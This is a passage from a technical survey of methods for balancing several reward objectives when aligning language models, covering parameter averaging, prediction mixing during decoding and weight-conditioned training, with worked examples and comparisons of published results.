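Now suppose that the preference weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The optimal logits are t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3, where t can be any number because adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities. A mixture's logits are the squares of its mixing proportions, which sum to one, so a mixture can produce the optimal logits only if t is at least 0 and their square roots sum to one. But at t = 0 the roots sum to 0 + 0.577 + 0.816 = 1.393, and a larger t increases the sum, so no average of the experts is optimal.

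The loss in this example is small. The table shows the value of the training goal, which is the weighted reward minus the KL penalty.

| Model | Mixing proportions | Value of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | none | 0.3333 |
| Average using the preference weights | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.3653 |
| Best average | about 0, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.3657 |
| Optimal model | none | 0.3700 |

The best average achieves about 88% of the possible improvement over the reference model. Its proportions differ slightly from the preference weights. Shi and colleagues warn that even when some average is optimal, the relation between the preference weights and the best proportions can be complicated, so using the weights as the proportions may give a worse result.

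The theorem shows that averaging fails for some network, with some rewards and preference weights. This rules out a general guarantee but gives no estimate of the loss from averaging in a real language model. If the experts differ only in their final linear layer, averaging their parameters is the same as averaging their logits, and the squares that made averaging fail do not arise.

Shi and colleagues also showed that averaging can fail because of how a network stores its behavior, even when each model works well on its own. An attention layer, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, multiplies two sets of parameters together, so reversing the signs of both sets leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Shi and colleagues did this to the last two layers of one of two T5-large experts tuned for relevance and factuality. Averaging the experts had worked about as well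 as mixing their predictions, but it worked noticeably worse after the reversal. Ordinary tuning from a shared starting model is unlikely to reverse signs on this scale.

### Bone Soups: training experts on blended rewards

Xie and colleagues argue that experts trained on only one reward are poor models to mix. Their method, Bone Soups, mixes "backbone models", each trained on a blend of all the rewards. In each blend, one reward gets a share β and the others split the remainder equally. (This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) The method still needs one training run per objective, plus short trial runs to choose β.

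With two objectives and β = 0.7, backbone A trains on 0.7r₁ + 0.3r₂ and backbone B on 0.3r₁ + 0.7r₂. The mixing proportions can no longer equal the preference weights, because an equal share of each reward is already built into the backbones to some extent. Bone Soups instead chooses proportions that make the blend of training rewards match the user's weights:

0.7λ_A + 0.3λ_B = w₁

0.3λ_A + 0.7λ_B = w₂

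Since the weights sum to one, the solution is λ_A = (w₁ − 0.3)/0.4 and λ_B = 1 − λ_A. For a user with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, this gives 0.75 of A and 0.25 of B, which is correct because 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gets backbone A unchanged, because A was trained with those weights.

For a user who cares only about the first objective, the mixed model's parameters are 1.75 times those of backbone A minus 0.75 times those of backbone B. The negative weight on B moves the mix past A, in the direction away from B. Ordinary soups never need to extrapolate like this, because their experts are already at the extremes.

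The two-parameter example earlier in this section shows the effect of β. The middle columns give the weighted reward at three settings of the preference weights, and the last column gives the proportions for a user who cares only about the first objective.

| Method | Equal weights | All weight on objective 1 | All weight on objective 2 | Proportions for objective 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | −3.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
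| Bone Soups, β = 0.8 | −2.66 | −0.50 | −0.12 | 1.33 and −0.33 |
| Bone Soups, β = 0.7 | −2.61 | −0.73 | −0.18 | 1.75 and −0.75 |
| Bone Soups, β = 0.6 | −2.60 | −0.87 | −0.22 | 3 and −2 |
| Separately trained optimum | −2.60 | 0 | 0 | none |

Bone Soups almost eliminates the loss at equal weights but creates a smaller loss at the extremes. Lowering β improves results near equal weights but makes them worse at the extremes. It also makes the mixing proportions at the extremes larger, which magnifies any random differences between the two training runs. At β = 0.5, the backbones would have the same training reward, and the equations would have no unique solution.

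To choose β, Xie and colleagues trained backbones at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for 20% of the usual steps and kept the value with the highest hypervolume. With LLaMA-2-7B, Bone Soups then reached a hypervolume of 1.24 for helpfulness and harmlessness, against 1.06 for Rewarded Soups. The choice of β made little difference in question answering, where three versions, including β = 0.7 and β = 0.8, had hypervolumes between 0.33 and 0.35 for factuality and relevance. All three beat Rewarded Soups.

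Solving for the proportions mattered. When Xie and colleagues mixed the backbones using the preference weights directly, the mixed models did worse than Rewarded Soups on the pair of factuality and completeness, and only slightly better on the other two pairs.

Part of the gain may have come from a step after mixing, in which Xie and colleagues move the model's parameters 10 to 50% further from the starting model, choosing the distance on validation data. This can raise rewards just because the model drifts further from the reference model. Lee and colleagues left the step out because the released code tuned it on data that overlapped with the training set. With β = 0.7, Bone Soups still had a higher hypervolume than Rewarded Soups on all three pairs of objectives they tested. But Lee and colleagues also reported in October 2026 that Bone Soups' strong results are sensitive to β. A value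 that works for one pair may not work for another, so the short trial runs are an essential part of the method.

### Linearized experts and trained routers

Another approach is to make the network behave more linearly during training, so that the experts' changes add up predictably. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried this with a 1-billion-parameter model and got better trade-offs between helpfulness and verbosity than mixing ordinary experts gave. The evidence is limited because the reward scores came from only 100 prompts and the study had no models trained separately for each weighting.

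Hierarchical experts, a 2026 method by Lee and colleagues, starts with one existing model per objective and compresses the changes that tuning made to each into a small adapter. It also merges models to create further adapters for intermediate balances between the objectives. The developer then keeps the adapters and the underlying model fixed while training small networks called routers, which determine how to combine the adapters closest to the user's preference weights. This allows the mixing proportions to vary across the network, but unlike Rewarded Soups, the method requires training routers for particular balances.

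## Mixing predictions during generation

Prediction mixing keeps the experts separate and combines their predictions. Each expert reads the prompt and the response so far and gives a probability for every possible next token. A formula merges these probabilities into one distribution, the system picks a token from it, and all the experts continue from the same text. If the experts were perfect and a computer could apply the formula to whole responses, one such formula would do no worse than separate training. Parameter averaging has no such guarantee. In practice, experts are imperfect and systems work one token at a time, so prediction mixing can also fall short of separate training.

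### Why the experts' probabilities should be multiplied

Suppose that each expert is optimal for its own reward, and that all of them share a reference model and a KL coefficient β. By the closed-form solution given earlier, expert i has the probabilities

π_i(y | x) = πref(y | x) · exp( r_i(x, y) / β ) / Z_i(x)

Raising each expert's probability to the power of its preference weight and multiplying the results gives

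π₁^(w₁) · π₂^(w₂) = πref^(w₁ + w₂) · exp( [w₁r₁ + w₂r₂] / β ) / ( Z₁^(w₁) · Z₂^(w₂) )

The weights sum to one, so the reference model's probability appears exactly once. The Z terms depend only on the prompt, so they cancel when the products are rescaled to sum to one. The rescaled products give the optimal model for the weighted reward, which separate training would have aimed for. Shi and colleagues based multi-objective decoding (MOD) on this result.

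For example, suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference model, β is 1, and the objectives have equal weights. Each of the two experts gives its highest probability to a different response, and the third response is a compromise.

| Response | Rewards | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Product, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite of expert 1 | 2 and 0 | 0.574 | 0.078 | 0.274 | 0.326 |
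| Favorite of expert 2 | 0 and 2 | 0.078 | 0.574 | 0.274 | 0.326 |
| Compromise | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.452 | 0.348 |

The compromise has the highest weighted reward, 1.5 against 1 for the others. The product makes it the most likely response by a wide margin, while averaging the probabilities barely favors it. The value of the training goal is 1.167 for the reference model, 1.174 for the average and 1.196 for the product, so averaging achieves only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

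Averaging the experts' probabilities for whole responses amounts to choosing an expert at random and using its response. Multiplying them instead favors responses to which every expert assigns a reasonably high probability. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) points out that averaging next-token probabilities can also select a token that one expert favors but another gives a low probability, so the second expert has to continue from text it would rarely have generated.

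The result depends on the experts having the same β. If expert 1 had a β of 0.5 and expert 2 a β of 1, equal exponents would produce the optimum for weights of 2/3 and 1/3 instead of the equal weights the user wanted. An expert whose training stopped early may not match the formula for any β.

Besides preventing drift, the KL penalty preserves information that mixing needs. Suppose that four responses have rewards of (1, −1), (−1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0) on two objectives. Without a penalty, each expert would always give the response with the highest reward on its own objective. Both experts would give the third and fourth responses zero probability, so no mixing formula could distinguish the third, which is a good compromise, from the fourth. With the penalty, the experts' probabilities preserve the differences between all the rewards. Shi and colleagues proved that mixing needs a penalty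 that stops the experts from ever giving a response zero probability.

### What goes wrong one token at a time

Exact mixing would require adding up the products for every possible response. MOD instead multiplies the experts' probabilities for each next token and picks the token with the largest product. Shi and colleagues justify seeking the largest product by showing that the response with the largest product is the most likely under the reference model among all responses whose weighted reward reaches a certain threshold. But picking the top token at each step doesn't always produce the response with the largest product.

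Token-level mixing can go wrong even when the system samples tokens instead of taking the best one. Suppose responses are two tokens long, and both experts give A and B a probability of 0.5 each as the first token. After A, expert 1 gives the two possible continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while expert 2 gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After B, both experts give the same probabilities.

With equal weights, each response that starts with A has a product of √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15, so the two together have 0.3. The responses that start with B total 0.5. After rescaling, exact mixing gives A a probability of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. Token-level mixing gives A a probability of 0.5, because both experts assign it that probability at the first token.

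Suppose also that the experts split evenly after B, that the reference model gives all four responses equal probability, and that β is 1. The experts' probabilities then imply that the weighted reward is 0.51 lower for both responses starting with A than for those starting with B, so exact mixing makes A less likely. Token-level mixing reproduces the reference model, so it achieves none of the possible improvement, even though both experts are perfect.

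To correct the error, the system would have to multiply each token's product by the sum of the experts' products over all possible continuations after that token. This sum is 1 if the experts agree completely about what could follow and lower if they don't. In the example, it is 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6 after A and 1 after B. The error is therefore likely to matter most when an early choice, such as whether to refuse, determines how much the experts will disagree later.

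*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes an algorithm that approximates exact mixing. It grows many partial responses at once, gives each a weight, and regularly redraws the set, which tends to copy responses with high weights and drop those with low weights. If the algorithm chose tokens by token-level mixing in the example, half of the partial responses would start with A. After the second token, those would have a weight of 0.6, compared with 1 for the rest, so redrawing would reduce A's share to 0.375 on average. The result gets closer to the exact mixture as the number of partial responses grows. The algorithm can also work with bytes instead of tokens, so it can mix models that divide text differently.

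Imperfect experts are another source of error. Shi and colleagues assume that, for every response, the logarithm of each expert's probability is within L of the optimal expert's. They also assume that the KL divergence from the reference model to each expert, and to each optimal expert, is at most C. Exact mixing then falls short of the best possible value of the training goal, divided by β, by at most

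2 · exp(C) · L

The factor exp(C) is unnecessary. If every expert's probabilities are within a factor of exp(L) of the optimal ones, then so are the products and their total, which limits the loss to 2L. This is still a weak guarantee for long responses because L applies to the whole response, so errors of 0.01 per token could add up to 2 over 200 tokens. Neither bound includes the error from mixing one token at a time.

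### How MOD compared with soups and separate training

Shi and colleagues first tested MOD on Reddit summaries, using LLaMA-2-7B. They trained one expert for summary quality and another for faithfulness to the source, then compared eleven weightings of the two experts. MOD's Pareto front was generally above the fronts of Rewarded Soups and models trained separately with multi-objective RLHF. This was an easy test of mixing, because the two objectives barely conflict.

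The other LLaMA-2-7B task was a chat assistant scored for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. MOD clearly beat Rewarded Soups for every pair of objectives, but it did worse than multi-objective RLHF at balancing harmlessness and humor.

With all three objectives weighted equally, MOD had a weighted score of 0.44, against 0.39 for Rewarded Soups. Shi and colleagues report this as a 12.8% improvement, but the percentage depends on the rewards' arbitrary zero points. Adding 3 to every reward would reduce it to 1.5%.

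The table shows the weighted scores at all ten settings where Shi and colleagues mixed the three experts. The last two columns, calculated from the experts' own scores, show what a developer could get without mixing. One is the highest weighted score of any single expert. The other is the weighted score from choosing an expert at random for each request, with the preference weights as the probabilities.

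| Weights for helpfulness, harmlessness, humor | MOD | Rewarded Soups | Best single expert | Random expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.27 | 0.99 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Equal | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
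| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.37 | 1.06 |

MOD beat Rewarded Soups at seven of the ten settings. The three where it lost all put at least 40% of the weight on helpfulness. MOD also did better than a random choice of expert at nearly every setting. But the best single expert had a higher weighted score than either mixture at all ten. For example, the humor expert alone scored 0.66 at equal weights.

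A mixture with a lower reward than a single expert could still be optimal if the expert had drifted far enough from the reference model. The ideal mixture maximizes the weighted reward minus the KL penalty, and experts that pull in different directions partly cancel out, which keeps the mixture closer to the reference model. Shi and colleagues didn't measure the drift, so their results don't show whether the mixture was optimal. They explain that MOD's greedy decoding doesn't produce a distribution to sample from, and offer example responses as evidence that the drift was small. They could have measured it by sampling from the mixed next-token probabilities.

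For safety tuning, Shi and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train two experts from Alpaca-7B, one on helpfulness comparisons and the other on safety comparisons. MOD's front was generally above that of Rewarded Soups and slightly below that of separate training with MODPO. The test used only 200 prompts, so small differences between the fronts may be noise.

They also tested deliberately undertrained experts. They stopped training Mistral-7B experts for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity early, then mixed them equally and scored the responses on five qualities. MOD averaged 59.5, compared with 57.8 for Rewarded Soups and 59.0 for the best expert. They repeated the experiment with three other penalties in place of the KL penalty, adapting the mixing formula for two and keeping the original formula for the third. MOD beat Rewarded Soups every time but beat the best expert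 only once.

Shi and colleagues also mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the mixture solved 45.1% of coding problems and 44% of math problems, compared with 41.7% and 33% for the coding model alone. With equal weights, it solved only 22% of the coding problems, fewer than any of the three models solved alone. The optimality result doesn't apply here because the models were not all tuned from the same reference model with the same β, so a developer would have to find good weights by testing.

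### Steering a frozen model with smaller ones

MOD needs a tuned model for each objective, which takes a lot of compute if the models are large. Shi and colleagues describe a version that instead tunes small models and uses them to steer a large, frozen one. It multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the mixed small experts' probability to that of the small model before tuning. If the small experts are optimal, this ratio is proportional to exp(weighted reward / β) for a whole response, so multiplying the large model's probabilities by it gives the large model's own optimum, by the same formula as before.

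An ordinary reward model can't easily take the place of the small experts, because it learns to score complete responses and can be unreliable on unfinished ones. Completing every candidate before scoring it is very slow. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, trained a reward model that is itself a language model. The reward for a response is the sum of the logarithms of this model's token probabilities, so each token has its own reward. Training uses ordinary comparisons and raises the total for the preferred response above the total for the other. For several objectives, the developer trains one such model for each and chooses tokens with probabilities proportional to

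πbase(token) · ρ₁(token)^(w₁/β) · ρ₂(token)^(w₂/β)

where πbase is the frozen model, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reward models' probabilities.

Xu and colleagues proved that this form of reward model can represent any reward over complete responses. Given a reward r, dividing exp(r) by its sum over all responses to the prompt gives a probability distribution. Its logarithm differs from r only by a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect the optimal model. But the proof applies to whole responses, while GenARM rescales the probabilities at every token, so it has the same look-ahead problem as MOD.

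In tests with a single overall preference, GPT-4 judged GenARM's responses about as good as those of a model tuned with direct preference optimization. Counting ties as half a win, GenARM won 51% of comparisons against that model, while a method that applied an ordinary reward model to partial responses won 27%.

Xu and colleagues used GenARM to steer Alpaca-7B toward helpfulness and harmlessness, and had GPT-4 compare the steered model's responses to 500 prompts with those of the untuned model. GenARM's front was above that of Rewarded Soups and comparable to that of multi-objective RLHF. This is encouraging for mixing, but the methods weren't compared at equal steering strength. GenARM's exponent on the helpfulness model fell from 1 to 0 as its exponent on the harmlessness model rose from 0 to 5, while the proportions in Rewarded Soups always summed to one. GenARM could therefore move further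 from the starting model toward harmlessness.

Another approach is to steer with value models, which predict the reward that an unfinished response will eventually get. MAVIS, a method from 2025, trains a small value model for each objective and combines their predictions according to the user's weights. Whether this solves the look-ahead problem depends on which continuation the predictions are based on. In the two-token example, if each value model predicted the reward of the best continuation for its own objective, its prediction would be 0.59 higher after A than after B, because each expert's top response starts with A. The combined predictions would then favor A, even though the experts' top responses differ. Predictions based on a continuation that serves both objectives, or on an ordinary one from the reference model, would instead reflect that A leads to worse compromises. Value predictions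 can also be used for goals other than a weighted sum. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, aims to improve the worst-performing objective.

### One reward model for every balance

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, argue that GenARM's reward models conflict because each is trained without regard to the others. They use a single reward model instead, which takes the preference weights as an input. At each training step, the developer draws random preference weights and trains the model on comparisons for every objective, weighted accordingly. The preference weights control a small matrix inside the model's adapter, so changing them changes the reward model's parameters. According to *UniARM* (2026), GenARM combines the outputs of several reward models, while PARM combines parameters within one. PARM is thus a conditioned model,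 but it steers another model instead of writing the response itself.

Lin and colleagues compared the methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, steering first Alpaca-7B and then Alpaca-65B with 7-billion-parameter reward models. They also used 1.1-billion-parameter models to steer LLaMA-2-7B-Chat for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. In the last two tests, they used the version of MOD that steers a frozen model. Each cell gives the hypervolume, then the preference-weighted score. Hypervolumes are comparable only within a column.

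| Method | Alpaca-7B | Alpaca-65B | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, three objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.8, 1.40 | not tested | not tested |
| MOD | 90.0, 2.15 | 96.6, 2.94 | 42.9, 0.92 |
| GenARM | 99.3, 0.80 | 114.8, 1.81 | 44.4, 0.93 |
| PARM | 113.4, 2.59 | 121.7, 3.46 | 82.1, 1.42 |

PARM did best on both measures in every test. On Alpaca-7B, it was trained for two passes through the data and the other methods for one. But its lead was even larger in the three-objective test, where all the methods were trained for one pass.

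On the Alpaca models, GenARM covered more area than MOD but had a much lower preference-weighted score, because its points were clustered and users often didn't get the balance they requested. Lin and colleagues attribute this to training the reward models separately. A simpler explanation could be that one reward model steers more strongly than the other at the same weight, much as an expert with a lower β does. Xu and colleagues let the exponent for harmlessness go five times as high as the one for helpfulness, while Lin and colleagues used the preference weights directly.

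Lin and colleagues included no separately trained models, so their results rank the cheaper methods without showing how much quality those methods give up.

### Training the mixture as a whole

In all these methods except PARM, the developer trains each part separately and then mixes them. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISM, which trains the parts together. PRISM uses one language model with a separate learned prefix for each objective. Each prefix creates a branch of the model that acts as the expert for that objective. Another prefix creates a negative branch, which learns to produce responses that fail on at least one objective.

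At each token, PRISM takes the weighted sum of the positive branches' logits and subtracts γ times the negative branch's logits. The positive weights sum to 1 + γ, so subtracting γ leaves a total weight of 1, and the reference model again appears exactly once in the product. The negative branch lowers the probability of tokens that tend to lead to failure on any objective. Training it changes only its own prefix, so the shared model doesn't learn to produce bad responses.

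During training, the mixture generates the responses, and each branch learns from their scores. This addresses a weakness of MOD, whose experts never train on text that the mixture generated. When Liang and colleagues instead let each branch generate its own training responses, accuracy on a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-3B fell from 36.2% to 34.6% by one scoring method and from 53.5% to 52.5% by another. Removing the negative branch reduced accuracy by about as much. Both effects are small, and Liang and colleagues don't report how much they vary between training runs.

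PRISM also did better than reinforcement learning that maximized a sum of the rewards. On the Alpaca dataset, PRISM scored 3.17 for helpfulness and 3.65 for harmlessness, compared with 3.03 and 3.49. Its largest gain was on science questions, with rewards for correct answers and for following a required format. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it scored 62.7 overall, against 45.0 for the best alternative, and most of that lead came from learning the format much better. With Qwen2.5-3B, the lead was only 0.6 points. Liang and colleagues also report a lead of 8.0 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B, but one of the averages behind that figure doesn't match its components, and recalculating that average reduces the lead to 2.6 points.

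These results show that a mixture can beat a model trained on the combined reward, but they give little evidence of how well PRISM covers a range of balances between objectives. Liang and colleagues tested its steering at only three settings, each giving one branch a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25. The favored objective did best each time. The researchers didn't compare PRISM with MOD or Rewarded Soups.

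Karouzos and Aletras later tested an adapted version of PRISM over eleven settings for helpfulness and harmlessness. On Qwen3.5-9B, their own method spanned almost 2 points on each objective, while none of the four conditioned baselines, including PRISM, spanned more than 0.30 for helpfulness or 0.38 for harmlessness. Training the parts together therefore doesn't ensure that users can steer the mixture very far.

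## Training one model to follow a stated balance

Mixing uses a formula to reach balances between objectives that no expert model was trained on. A conditioned model is trained on those balances directly, with the requested balance as part of its input.

Some methods give the model target scores, such as 1.5 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness, and train it to write responses that would get those scores. Others give it preference weights, such as 70% and 30%, and train it to maximize the weighted reward. Targets only work well if someone knows which scores are attainable together. With weights, the model has to learn this in training. But targets are easier to train on, because an existing response can be labeled with the scores it gets, so ordinary supervised training is enough. Those scores don't determine which weights to label the response with, since it could be the best choice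 at many weightings or at none.

### Training on target scores

SteerLM, a method from 2023, puts ratings for several attributes in the prompt and tunes the model to reproduce responses with those ratings. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) use the same idea but aim to cover the Pareto front. They score every response in an existing dataset with each reward model and rescale each reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They write the scores after the prompt, rounded to one decimal place, and tune the model to predict the response from the prompt and scores, which lets it learn from bad responses too because the scores mark them as bad.

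If training were perfect, the model would reproduce the dataset's own distribution, restricted to responses with the requested scores s:

p(y | x, s) = p_data(y | x) / p_data(s | x)

The denominator is the total probability of all responses to the prompt that have those scores. Supervised tuning therefore selects among the kinds of responses in the data and doesn't search for better ones.

Yang and colleagues convert a user's stated weights into target scores by assuming a shape for the region of attainable scores and picking the point in it with the highest weighted sum. Setting each target in proportion to its weight, from the lowest score in the data at a weight of 0 to the highest at a weight of 1, would put both targets halfway up their ranges at equal weights, which is usually far from the front. If the assumed region is a quarter disc, each target is the weight divided by the square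 root of the sum of squared weights. If it is a square, there is no trade-off, and the best point is the maximum on every objective whatever the weights. To make the targets depend on the weights in this case, they keep the maximum for any objective with at least an equal share of the weight and lower the target proportionally for objectives with less.

The table gives the targets for two objectives, with 0 as the lowest score in the data and 1 as the highest.

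| Weights | Proportional | Quarter disc | Adjusted square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.92 and 0.39 | 1 and 0.60 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 and 1 |

The proportional rule did worst in tests. The other two performed about equally well. Yang and colleagues chose the adjusted square for its simplicity.

### Requests for scores that no training response has

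At equal weights, the adjusted square sets the target at both the highest helpfulness and the highest harmlessness in the dataset. When objectives conflict, there may be no such response to learn from. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores that Lee and colleagues compared had a rank correlation of about −0.65. If the scores were jointly normal with a correlation of −0.65, about one response in 1,000 would be at least one standard deviation above average on both, compared with one in 40 if the scores were independent.

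When a combination never occurs in the training data, the formula above divides by zero, so the data don't determine what the model should do and it has to extrapolate. Yang and colleagues found that this can work for a single reward, because requesting higher scores led to higher scores. When two targets are incompatible, nothing in the training loss determines which should take priority. The model might meet one and ignore the other, or produce a response that the reward models can't score reliably.

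Their online stage adds data closer to the front. The developer takes random training prompts, sets all targets but one to the maximum, and gives the remaining one a random value. The tuned model generates responses to these requests, and the reward models score them. The developer keeps the responses that reach a threshold, such as the 70th percentile, on at least one objective, and tunes the model further on them and on original data filtered in the same way. The new data can get only as close to the front as the model's own responses do. The filter is also lenient, since a refusal with an excellent harmlessness score passes however unhelpful it is.

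### Training on preference weights

Weight-conditioned training replaces the fixed dataset with a loop. The developer draws preference weights at random and gives them to the model along with a prompt. The model generates responses, the reward models score them on every objective, and the same weights combine the scores into one reward. An update then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely for that prompt and those weights. Over many rounds, this maximizes the usual training goal averaged over the weightings:

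E_w { E[ w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x, w) ‖ πref ) }

Suppose the model can either answer a borderline request, with rewards of 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, or refuse it, with rewards of −1 and 2. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, answering earns 1.4 and refusing earns −0.4. With the weights swapped, answering earns −0.4 and refusing earns 1.4. If both weightings are equally common, the updates push a model that ignores the stated weights equally toward answering and refusing, so it makes no progress. It can raise its average reward only by responding differently to different weights.

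*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version, MO-ODPO, that learns from pairs of responses. The model generates two responses under the drawn weights, and the one with the higher weighted score counts as preferred. Direct preference optimization then raises its probability relative to the other's. The reward models receive only the original prompt, without the stated weights, so the weights can't influence their scores.

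Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, proved that training on the average result across weightings recovers the whole Pareto front under two assumptions. The model must be able to represent any distribution over responses at a given weighting, and a single set of parameters must be able to reach the optimum at every weighting. The average is highest when the result at each weighting is as high as possible, and the second assumption guarantees that one model can achieve this. They consider both assumptions easy to satisfy, but the second assumes an answer to the main question about conditioned models, which is whether one set of parameters can serve every balance without loss.

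### Where the weights enter

The simplest way to give a model the weights is to put them in the prompt. MO-ODPO lists each objective's name and weight before the user's text. MAESTRO, the method of Lee and colleagues, states the weights as percentages and adds a short description of each objective. Without the descriptions, it covered the extremes of the trade-off less well. Using the prompt requires no change to the model's architecture, but the model has to learn what the numbers mean, and Lee and colleagues suggest that a longer user prompt weakens the effect of the stated weights.

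This skill can carry over to pairs of objectives the model wasn't trained on. Lee and colleagues trained a model to balance either harmlessness and helpfulness or humor and helpfulness, then tested it on the other pair by changing only the prompt. Its results covered most of a trade-off front, with a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's under the same instructions.

Other methods use the weights to set the model's parameters. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues proposed one in *Conditional Language Policy* (2024), which keeps a copy of some parameters for each objective and combines the copies according to the weights. The method resembles Rewarded Soups, except that the model is trained with the copies combined. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), the method applies the weights in the attention layers, which saves parameters.

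Panacea builds the weights into an adapter. For each adapted parameter matrix W₀, it computes

W = W₀ + (shared changes) + s · ( w₁u₁v₁ᵀ + w₂u₂v₂ᵀ )

Each objective has its own change to the matrix, uvᵀ, built from two vectors. The shared changes don't depend on the preference weights. The developer trains the vectors, the shared changes and the scaling factor s together. The scaling matters because the corresponding numbers in the shared part were only about 0.00001 to 0.01, so unscaled preference weights could dominate them.

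Like Panacea, LambdaMix (Karouzos and Aletras) combines its parts at request time, as a soup does, but trains them together. It gives each objective a whole adapter, whereas Panacea gives each objective one component.

| Method | Request | Where it enters | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | Attribute ratings | Prompt | Supervised |
| Rewards-in-Context | Target scores | Prompt | Supervised, partly on its own responses |
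| Conditional Language Policy | Weights | Blend of parameter copies | Reinforcement learning |
| Panacea | Weights | One component per objective in each adapter | Reinforcement learning, direct preference optimization or supervised |
| MO-ODPO | Weights | Prompt | Direct preference optimization on generated pairs |
| MAESTRO | Weights | Prompt | Reinforcement learning |
| LambdaMix | Weights | Blend of adapters | Reinforcement learning |

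### The original comparisons with soups and separate training

Yang and colleagues compared Rewards-in-Context with Rewarded Soups and with models trained separately by multi-objective RLHF, all based on LLaMA-2-7B. They scored responses to 2,000 test prompts, using five weightings of the objectives for separate training and a finer grid for the other two methods. On the plots for helpfulness with harmlessness and helpfulness with humor, Rewards-in-Context had the outermost front, followed by separate training, which consistently beat Rewarded Soups.

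Rewards-in-Context had a larger lead on Reddit summaries, but the methods started from different models there. The two reinforcement learning methods started from a model already tuned on preferred summaries, which had become less faithful to the source posts. Rewards-in-Context started from the original LLaMA-2, whose summaries scored highly for faithfulness. Yang and colleagues suggest that this difference explains the gain, so the gain is little evidence of how well target scores work as a form of request. The method's results may also depend on which reward models score the responses. When Lee and colleagues rescored responses with reward models that no method had trained on, the Rewards-in-Context front fell well inside those of the reinforcement learning methods.

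The preprint of *Conditional Language Policy* (*CLP*, 2024) compares Pareto fronts for two rewards, ROUGE and a factuality score. The full version of CLP and a model given the reward weights in its prompt both dominated Rewarded Soups. The full version's front was also wider than the prompted model's, so users could shift the balance between the two rewards further.

Zhong and colleagues compared Panacea with Rewarded Soups on two to ten objectives. The hypervolumes in the table are for training on a weighted sum and are comparable only within a row.

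| Objectives and base model | Training | Rewarded Soups | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, LLaMA | Reinforcement learning | 517 | 915 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, LLaMA | Direct preference optimization | 0.319 | 0.322 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, LLaMA-2 | Reinforcement learning | 519 | 840 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, LLaMA-2 | Direct preference optimization | 0.318 | 0.337 |
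| The same two and conciseness, LLaMA-2 | Reinforcement learning | 13,519 | 17,097 |
| The same two and conciseness, LLaMA-2 | Direct preference optimization | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| Three chat objectives, Llama 3 | Supervised | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Ten chat objectives, Llama 3 | Supervised | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Panacea led in every row, by 26 to 77% with reinforcement learning but only 1 to 6% with direct preference optimization. Its twelvefold lead on ten objectives is exaggerated because volume multiplies small differences across dimensions. A ten-dimensional box with equal sides and a volume of 0.12 has sides of 0.81, while one with a volume of 0.01 has sides of 0.63. For three objectives, the corresponding sides are 0.79 and 0.66. By side length, Panacea's lead is about 28% with ten objectives and 20% with three.

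Gupta and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison of mixing and conditioning. They tuned PaLM 2 models of two sizes on dialogue and Reddit summaries. To keep training comparable, they trained MO-ODPO for two passes through the data and each of the two experts in a soup for one. One soup used experts trained by reinforcement learning, and another used experts trained with the same online preference algorithm as MO-ODPO.

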